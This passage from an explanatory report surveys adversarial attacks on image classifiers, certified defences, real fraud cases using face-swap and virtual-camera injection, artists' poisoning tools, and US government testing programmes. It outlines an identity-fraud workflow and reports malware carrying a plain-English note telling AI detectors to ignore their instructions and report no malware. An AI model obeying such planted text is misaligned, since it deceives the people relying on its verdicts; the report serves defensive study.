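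The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072.

| Measure | Natural images of a class | Images an ordinary network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |

The paper's opening figure compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures. Both comparisons show a large gap, and the gap is even larger on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's set fills over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions by the participation ratio, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave much the same result whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

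Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to enter it. In their simplified model the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, and the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term falls from 509 for d = 20 to 2 for d = 3,060. In their simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

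A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The simplified model shows the direction of the effect but doesn't account for perturbations as small as the real ones.

### Cause or correlation?

The researchers tested their theory on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from them. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times that of natural images. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise. But in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and people could recognise the animals in the samples. ImageNet networks showed the same overall pattern.

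This is good evidence of a correlation, because none of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. But adversarial training could easily produce both effects. It forces the network to keep the same label around each training picture, which pushes other classes' regions away and may shrink them as a side effect.

The sampling method raises another difficulty. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change to the starting noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise. The study used a million samples, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The measured figure of 3,060 may therefore show little more than that the search barely changed the noise. That would still be striking, because nearly any noise image would then lie close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat, but the number of dimensions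 was supposed to explain that closeness.

Salvatore and colleagues partly answer this by starting from natural pictures as well as noise. For one class, trucks, the distances from natural pictures were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were closely correlated across the networks. This supports the link with ordinary attacks but doesn't separate cause from effect. A better test would train networks to have smaller sets without showing them attacked pictures, and see whether their robust accuracy rises. The researchers propose reducing the dimension through new training methods but haven't yet shown that this works.

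### Robust networks and human categories

A robust network may still categorize images differently than people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. One might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. For each picture, ten people chose between the two labels.

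On pictures made to target them, the four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When two networks give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the average for the pair is always 50%, however good the networks are. The main finding is that no network matched people's choices far more often than the others, although the test allowed for that result.

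The results for 17 other robust networks are a fairer measure, because the pictures were not designed to target them. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often, but all of them came from near the top of the leaderboard, and a wider range of robustness might have shown a link.

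These results don't contradict the dimension study, which treats a smaller set as necessary for robustness but doesn't claim that a smaller set gives the network human categories. They count against using robust accuracy as a substitute for comparing a network with people. Adversarial training controls the label only within a small distance of ordinary pictures, and the generated pictures were farther away than that.

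### Proofs by bound propagation

Researchers can prove that a particular network resists every attack within a budget without knowing why adversarial examples exist. One way is to replace each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculate the resulting ranges layer by layer.

Suppose two pixel values, a and b, are both 0.50 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.03, so both stay between 0.47 and 0.53. A unit that computes 2a − b must then lie between 2 × 0.47 − 0.53 = 0.41 and 2 × 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.59. Repeating this calculation through the rest of the network gives bounds on the final scores. If the lower bound for "panda" is above the upper bound for every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

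The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.41 and 0.59, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always 0, but the method treats the units separately and gives a range from −0.18 to 0.18. The excess grows with each layer, until the proof fails even for pictures whose classification no attack can change. Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input, or split the problem into many cases, but they take much more computation.

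Engineers usually train a network to make a proof of robustness succeed, or choose a design in which a small input change can't grow as it passes through the layers. SortNet, a 2022 design of the second kind, has a certified robust accuracy of about 40% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about 55%, far below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because the proof uses only the classifier's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work uses. From an ordinary classifier f, they build a smoothed classifier g:

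g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + η,

where η is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ in every value. If f gives the winning class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with area p to its left. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

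The proof asks how badly a change δ could hurt. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and f labels 90% of the cloud "panda". Adding δ to the picture moves the whole cloud. The defender doesn't know where the "panda" region lies, so the proof assumes the worst shape, a flat wall at right angles to δ with the attacker moving the cloud straight towards it. After the move, the share still labelled "panda" is at least

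Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

For a change of length 0.4, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.8) = Φ(0.48), or 68%, so g still outputs "panda". At a length of 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Real regions are rarely this unfavourable, so g may well give the same output under larger changes than the proof covers.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

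1. Classify about 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the label and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, step 3 gives about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If all 100,000 do, the radius is still only about 1.9, because no finite sample can prove that p is 1. For each picture, the guarantee requires running the network 100,000 times and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

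The radius is also smaller than it sounds. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a change of length 0.64 alters each value by 0.64 / 388 = 0.00165, or about 0.4 of a grey level. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by nearly ten times as much. An attacker could instead change a single value by 163 levels, but few real attackers would want to.

Raising σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, so p falls. A σ of 0.5 is half the full brightness range. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, eased this problem by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The diffusion model is part of f, so the proof covers the whole system. DiffPure does something similar, but without a proof.

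### Masking out patches

Guarantees that cover only small changes to an image don't protect against adversarial patches, so *PatchCleanser* covers parts of the image with masks. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
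2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label, add every other mask in turn, and classify again. If all these labels match the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a stop sign look like a toaster under most masks. The mask that hides the patch still gives "stop sign", which is a minority label. The patch stays hidden when a second mask is added, so every second mask also gives "stop sign" and the system returns that label. If "toaster" is the minority label instead, one of the second masks will hide the patch and give "stop sign", so "toaster" fails the check.

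This defense works for every patch within the assumed size if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, which the defender can check directly. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, so the proof takes a few hundred runs of the network, far fewer than smoothing needs.

The guarantee suits physical attacks better than one that holds only for small changes. It depends on how much of the picture the patch covers, not on how the patch looks after printing or in poor light. But it fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, or if the attacker uses several patches that no single mask can hide. A patterned shirt seen from nearby could easily be too large.

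### Certified accuracies and what they leave out

The table gives some of the strongest published results from 2021 to 2024. The CIFAR-10 figure for smoothing comes from *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which used a diffusion model as the classifier.

| Pictures and allowed change | Method | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | about 40% |
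| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion classifier | over 70% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing with diffusion cleaning | 71% |
| ImageNet, one square patch covering 2% of the picture | *PatchCleanser* | 62% |

Smoothing has improved quickly since Cohen and colleagues' original ImageNet result of 49% at the same distance. Progress on the ℓ∞ budget has been much slower. SortNet reaches 40%, compared with 73.71% for the best network on RobustBench, though a better attack could still lower the RobustBench figure but not SortNet's.

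Trusov and colleagues write that provable defences lower accuracy, require heavy computation, and protect only against small changes under a measure fixed in advance. The last drawback is the most serious against real attackers. A certificate for an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 doesn't cover a rotated picture, a change of lighting or a thick border, which usually change the pixels by much more.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but when a system is in use the correct labels are unknown, and it can certify a wrong label as easily as a right one. A certified network also keeps the old label if the attacker's change actually turns the object into something else.

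## Incidents, practitioner surveys and attacks seen in use

Laboratory results and proofs show which attacks on recognition systems are possible, but it is harder to find out which ones attackers use in practice, because the evidence comes from incident records, a few companies' data and surveys of engineers. Most of the attackers in these sources used simple tricks, and no case described below shows a criminal computing a perturbation.

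### Cases in the ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It labels each case as an incident or an exercise, which usually means a test by researchers or a company's own staff. The table lists six cases that involve image or face recognition.

| Target | Label | What happened | Computed perturbation? |
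|---|---|---|---|
| Face check at a Shanghai tax office | Incident | Two fraudsters supplied a generated video | None mentioned |
| Clearview AI, a face-search company | Incident | Researchers registered an account on a badly configured code store | No |
| Identity checks at financial services | Incident | A seller offered criminals a deepfake tool, ProKYC | None mentioned |
| Mobile identity checks | Exercise | A security company's testers supplied a face-swapped video | None mentioned |
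| A new Microsoft image product | Exercise | Microsoft's testers altered an image automatically until the model got it wrong | Yes |
| A commercial face identification service | Exercise | MITRE's testers used physical objects to get a chosen wrong identity | Probably |

The tax fraud is the most expensive of the six. According to MITRE, it began in 2018, and the two men behind it set up a shell company and collected $77 million through false invoices. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, adds that they used a virtual camera app to pass the generated video to the face check. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) called this an "adversarial attack". The term is defensible in a broad sense because the men meant to deceive a recognition system, but readers could easily and wrongly attribute the $77 million loss to the perturbations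 that researchers study.

The label "incident" also needs care. Security researchers got into Clearview's code repository, but they didn't alter any input. MITRE included the case because someone with the same access to the training data could have made the model misclassify faces. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company Cato found the ProKYC tool on sale. The entry describes how a criminal could use the tool but doesn't name a victim.

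Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed supposedly real attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and examined eight others. Several were academic work or came from researchers who reported the weakness to the company so it could fix it. One used a patterned sticker on a hat to stop a face recogniser from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues point out that any guard who saw such an obvious sticker would know the wearer was hiding something.

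ATLAS also includes a transfer attack on an email filter. Researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's model and used what they learned from it to write messages that got past the real one. This was also an exercise, but it shows that the method works against a filter in daily use.

### Presentation and injection attacks

Someone who opens a bank account on a phone usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the two faces and runs a liveness check for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. The check may require the person to blink or turn their head.

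In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows something to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a second phone. Wearing the spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues printed is also a presentation attack, although the frames' pattern was computed. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's output with a false feed. According to Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition*, the feed can be a recording, a live face swap or an entirely fabricated video.

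The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes a typical injection attack on an identity check:

1. Steal, buy, forge or generate an identity document.
2. Make a face-swapped picture or video that matches the photograph on the document.
3. Use a virtual camera to feed it to the app in place of the real camera's output.
4. Switch between emulated phones, so that the company can't link several accounts to one device.
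5. Route the traffic through other people's internet connections to hide its origin.

The face matcher can work correctly here, comparing two pictures of the same face and reporting a match. The system fails because it treats the video as if it came from a camera pointed at the applicant. Checking that the phone and the app are genuine might therefore help, but adversarial training would not.

An injected video bypasses the camera, so a perturbation added to it would keep its exact pixel values unless the app compressed the video. Nothing in the descriptions above suggests that fraudsters have needed such perturbations.

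### What the tools on sale can do

The Forum's researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that people had discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those could send their output to a virtual camera. Six of the 17 preserved subtle facial expressions, and none could clone a voice without other software. About 11 were meant for entertainment or social media.

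Three of the injection tools were free, and the others cost from about $10 to $3,000. Most seemed unlikely to reliably defeat a modern check that used unpredictable prompts and tested for app tampering.

The Forum concludes that some face-swapping tools can already undermine identity checks. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers didn't test the face swaps and relied on the tools' documentation and websites, where sellers have reason to exaggerate. The sample also came from places where people advertise such tools, so it doesn't show how many fraudsters use them or how often they succeed.

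In the mobile exercise in ATLAS, testers at iProov, a biometrics company, used widely available face-swap and virtual camera software to pass liveness checks and complete verification under a false identity, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025). They did this in a test environment, and iProov sells protection against such attacks. In *The Living Dead* (2023), Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 software kits that Android apps use for face recognition, and also pointed to hacking kits on sale.

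### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Phishing gives better evidence about real attackers, because phishers face image recognition every day. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023) that some security companies use detectors that check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's. To evade these detectors, a phisher needs a page that convinces people but doesn't resemble the brand's page closely enough for the detector to match the two.

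Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which analyses snapshots of web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. For example, a phisher can write a brand's name in capitals or a different typeface, or delay the logo until the detector has taken its snapshot.

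Apruzzese's team also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They left open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Some later papers repeat the finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. It relies on their work from three years earlier rather than on a new search.

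The phishing sample is also small. The web page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random sample and none contained a computed perturbation, up to about 3% of all such pages could still contain one. At a rate of 3%, a random sample of 100 would include no such perturbations about 5% of the time.

### What companies say

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 companies in 11 industries in 2020. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of the companies (21%) were ready to assign people to building robust models. Even if the sample had been random, it is so small that the share in a wider population could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Most of the companies knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to study or prevent them, according to the paper on *Ares*, a framework for simulating attackers and defenders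 (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022). One company said the subject "looks futuristic".

A later survey by Grosse and colleagues, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Every kind was possible in some real setting, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that companies seldom expose.

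These surveys are good evidence about priorities and access but much weaker evidence about how often attacks occur, because engineers can only report attacks that somebody noticed. They also predate the wide use of agents that read screenshots and act on them, so companies may answer differently today.

### Members of the public who do compute perturbations

Artists and people worried about their privacy have probably been the main users of computed perturbations outside research. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks as both threats and defences, lists protection against unwanted face recognition among the useful applications.

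Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues released in 2020, alters photographs before their owner posts them. For a photograph x, it looks for a perturbation that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(z)‖, with the visible difference kept below a limit,

where Φ is a network that turns a face into an embedding and z is a photograph of somebody else. If a company collects the altered photographs to train or stock a face recogniser, it learns the wrong embedding for that person. An ordinary photograph taken later in the street should then fail to match. This makes Fawkes a form of poisoning.

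Shan's team reported that Fawkes gave at least 95% protection, falling to about 80% if a company also had some unaltered photographs of the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in 2021 that people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times, but it gave them a false sense of security. A company could train its recogniser on altered pictures, or wait for a newer model that the old perturbations didn't affect. Users have to choose the perturbation before posting a photograph and can't change the copies others have already collected.

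Glaze and Nightshade, from the same group at the University of Chicago, target image generators. Glaze shifts a painting's embedding towards another style, so that a generator trained on the artist's work learns to imitate that style instead of the artist's. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator. It might alter a picture of a dog so that its embedding resembles a cat's, and a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The group reported that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a leading generator's output for one prompt.

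Both tools had the same problem as Fawkes. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues showed that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, greatly weakened Glaze and similar protections. LightShed, a more specialised method that Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a network on protected pictures to reproduce the perturbation, then subtracts it. The researchers reported that it recognised pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. Artists may still benefit from the tools, because a company that collects billions of pictures might not clean each one, but they can't rely on them to stop somebody who wants to copy a particular style.

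Fawkes was popular, and using it took no knowledge of gradients because the program did the computation. Technical difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain why fraudsters don't use perturbations.

### The argument that attackers have cheaper options

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers pick the easiest method that works and have to defeat a whole system, not just the model. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. Attackers also see the result only after a delay, so they can't easily tell which change helped.

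Experience helped attackers in a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Only three of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave any cost in dollars.

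Raff and colleagues give similar examples. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could more easily alter the patient's record, and malware authors can hide their code with ready-made packing software. In June 2025, according to MITRE, Check Point Research found malware whose author had tried an even simpler method, a note in plain English telling any AI detector to ignore its instructions and report no malware. The note didn't work on the models Check Point tested.

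Raff and colleagues also calculated when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as clean ones, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if

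p · A > z.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in every 100 is an attack, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. With the 7.6-point accuracy gap that *VanillaBench* measured on CIFAR-10, 8% of all inputs would have to be attacks for the robust model to break even.

With the same accuracies and one attack in 100,000 inputs, a successful attack would have to do about 8,700 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to change the result. That is possible for a fraudulent transfer but unlikely for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

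This calculation is weak because p isn't fixed. Fraudsters share methods that work, so attacks that were rare when a company accepted the risk may become common after the first success. Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models where attackers can take the product apart at home. Their example is the antivirus program Cylance, which researchers fooled by adding harmless text to malicious files. The same reasoning applies to an image filter that runs on the user's phone.

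### The argument that nobody looks

A successful perturbation leaves little trace. If a content filter already misses one in 20 forbidden pictures, an attacked picture that gets through looks like another ordinary miss. Nobody complains, because the uploader wanted that result, and a company that discovered the attack would have little reason to publish it. Incident databases depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. They can show that a method has worked and sometimes what it cost, but not how often attacks occur or succeed, because nobody knows how many attacks went unrecorded or how many attempts failed.

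The malware example shows that discovering attacks depends heavily on looking for them. Security companies routinely analyze suspicious files, which is how Check Point found even a trick that didn't work. Few companies examine misclassified photographs as carefully.

The phishing data from Apruzzese and colleagues consists of 9,000 samples about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who computes a perturbation can aim to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that did so would have passed as harmless and been left out of the data. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weak evidence that attackers don't use computed perturbations.

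A company could reduce the uncertainty using pictures it already holds. It could randomly sample those that its filter passed and people later reported, and test whether the filter's output changes after slight compression or blurring. If 1,000 such pictures contained no perturbation, the true share of perturbed pictures in this group would very probably be below 0.3%. The test would miss perturbations built to survive compression and blurring, but it would detect those made with standard software.

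For identity checks, the argument from cost is stronger, because the known frauds succeeded with a cheaper method. For content filters, there is too little public evidence to choose between the two arguments. Better defences could also change which methods fraudsters use. MITRE now recommends running deepfake detectors on untrusted video in biometric checks. As these detectors spread, plain face swaps will fail more often, and fraudsters who already inject files will have a reason to add perturbations. Carlini and Farid's transfer attack suggests that they might not need access to the detector.

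## Government research programmes and official tests

Some governments fund research on adversarial attacks, and some test recognition systems themselves. Government testers can use images that developers have never seen, compare commercial products by name, and examine military equipment that is unavailable to universities.

### GARD

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA (2019) justified the programme with the example of a stop sign that a classifier had read as a 45 mph speed limit, and wrote that in a real attack a self-driving car would accelerate through the sign. This claim went well beyond the evidence, because in the original experiment Eykholt and colleagues had tested their own classifiers on cropped images, not on a self-driving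 car.

DARPA's *GARD* page explains that most defences worked only against particular attacks, and that they were usually tested with simple measures that might have little to do with security. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests set in realistic scenarios. According to its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA planned to fund several teams for the first technical area and one for the second. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams under a four-year contract.

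GARD left four public resources:

- Armory, a virtual testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which the tester can change.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It existed before GARD, which paid to develop it further.
- APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.
- A Google Research repository contains "test dummies", simple versions of common defence ideas on which researchers can practise.

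According to MeriTalk, GARD's manager compared this openness to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. Shared software makes tests repeatable, but testers still need an adaptive attack.

### SABER

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests military systems instead of developing defences. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented it to possible contractors on March 12, 2025. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on a battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". Elsewhere, DARPA says that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories where they control the data and can see inside the model.

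SABER is meant to build a model red team, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses. The team will assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the work to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify things rather than generate text or pictures. Tampering with the computer that runs the model also counts as an attack. This fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers have to defeat a whole system and will use whatever works.

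DARPA's public pages describe SABER's aims but not its results. The military has an obvious reason to keep secret any pattern that defeats its own drones' vision systems, so this omission isn't a sign of failure.

### MediFor and SemaFor

DARPA has also funded work on manipulated media. Media Forensics (MediFor) began in 2016 and developed software that checks a picture or video at three levels:

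- Digital checks look for inconsistent pixels, such as a region with different camera noise from the rest.
- Physical checks look for impossible shadows, reflections or movements.
- Semantic checks compare the content with other information, such as the weather at the place and time given in the caption.

The software was meant to combine these checks into one integrity score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests for the programme and published datasets from them.

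DARPA's Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme followed around 2020. It concentrated on errors of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings, and added the tasks of tracing where a fake came from and judging whether it was made to do harm. Errors like mismatched earrings are a weak basis for a lasting detector, because better generators stop making them. Judging intent will still matter as generators improve, because many generated images are not meant to do harm. In 2024, DARPA released a catalogue of the programme's open-source tools and opened a public challenge for detectors of generated images.

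NIST continued the tests as the Open Media Forensics Challenge. Guan's *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC Briefing for IIRD)* describes the challenge as open to public researchers. To prevent bias, NIST keeps the team that makes the test data independent of the teams that build detectors. The data team can keep the original of a manipulated picture and a journal of each edit, so a tester can check whether a detector found the altered region as well as whether it classified the picture correctly.

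### How NIST classifies attacks

In March 2025, NIST published a new edition of its guide to attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, first separate predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. They then sort attacks on predictive systems in four ways:

- Stage: the attack happens during training or after deployment.
- Goal: the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation), or extract private information.
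- Capability: the attacker controls some of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code or the test inputs, or can only send queries.
- Knowledge: the attack is white-box, black-box or something in between (grey-box), for example when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

The table applies this scheme to some of the attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability |
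|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on a photograph | Deployment | Wrong output | Control of the input |
| Square Attack | Deployment | Wrong output | Queries |
| Backdoor triggered by a mark on a stop sign | Training and deployment | Wrong output | Control of training data and input |
| Copying an email filter by querying it | Deployment | Private information about the model | Queries |

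Attacks on chat models that accept pictures fit the guide's categories less neatly. Its index lists evasion, the guide's term for adversarial examples, only under predictive AI. But Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that generative models can do predictive tasks, as a chat model does when it describes an altered photograph. They also warn that an attack on one kind of input can defeat a model that combines several, as *SoundBreak* later showed with sound.

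No widely used learning algorithm has the kind of security proof that modern cryptography often relies on, so most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Only three classes have held up well enough to be promising: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which includes proofs by bound propagation. The first two lower accuracy, while formal verification takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to large networks or support every operation they use.

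Two of the guide's statements are stronger than the evidence. It calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, despite Yang and colleagues' counterexample on CIFAR-10. It also treats detecting adversarial examples as equivalent to classifying them robustly, without mentioning that the classifier in Tramèr's proof is slow and withstands perturbations only half as large as the detector does.

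Vassilev and colleagues also complain that papers use different assumptions and methods, so readers can't compare their results. RobustBench has largely solved this problem for small changes to CIFAR-10 images, but not for speech, video or physical attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences and plot robustness against accuracy to show whether a gain in one comes with a loss in the other, but all of their advice is voluntary.

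### NIST's test of face presentation attacks

The guide gives the example of the verification company ID.me, which recorded more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool checks used by US state agencies with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

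*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) measured how well software detects physical attacks of this kind. Between January 3 and February 28, 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces, none of which the developers could see. The attacks were of nine publicly documented types.

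The test had two tasks. In impersonation, the attacker wants to pass as somebody else, for example to open that person's bank account. In evasion, which has a narrower meaning here than in NIST's guide, the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised, for example at a casino door. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it was set to reject 1% of genuine still pictures.

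| Attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or photo on a tablet | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| The same, cropped to hide the edges and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0.0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

These figures make the technology look better than it is, because the best algorithm differs from row to row and a customer usually buys only one. Most of the 82 algorithms did much worse. The perfect score on silicone masks comes from only 207 pictures, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4%, even if the pictures were independent.

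A stricter setting catches more attacks but rejects more honest people. To miss only 1% of type 4 impersonations, the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine pictures. Ngan and colleagues found that adding together the scores of four accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation and most kinds of evasion.

The cropped pictures are the closest the test comes to an adaptive attack. Errors rose for every algorithm, in some cases steeply. Some algorithms had apparently relied on seeing the edge of a tablet or the hands holding it, which a fraudster can easily keep out of the frame.

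NIST did not test injected video, checks that ask the user to blink or turn, or cameras with extra sensors. The results therefore don't show whether these algorithms would have stopped the virtual cameras used in the Shanghai tax fraud. The tested products date from early 2023, and both the detectors and the masks may have changed since.

### NIST's tests of detectors of generated media

In NIST's GenAI programme, some teams build generators and others build detectors. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues, describes them as possible adversaries and defenders. The first pilot, in 2024, covered only text. NIST reported 48 valid submissions from six generator teams and 348 from 11 detector teams, and published the results in June 2025.

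NIST's work on images has taken longer. NIST said it planned to cover only pictures made entirely by AI in its image pilot, so the pilot would reveal little about real videos with swapped faces. NIST scheduled two challenges to launch in October 2026, one on generating and detecting text and one on watermarks in images. It listed challenges on generating and detecting images and audio as upcoming, without a date.

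A separate NIST project tests detectors on synthetic faces of nonexistent people to avoid using anyone's likeness. The researchers also run adversarial attacks on the pictures while keeping them realistic to people. NIST justifies the work by saying that detectors' performance falls by 45–50% between academic tests and real use. That range matches the drops that Chandra and colleagues found with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, so it is probably the same evidence, not an independent official measurement.

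NIST also plans to help forensic examiners test detection software themselves on the kinds of files they handle in casework. Such tests would be useful in court, because the software's average score on thousands of internet pictures may be a poor guide to how well it works on one compressed recording from a phone.

### The British deepfake challenge

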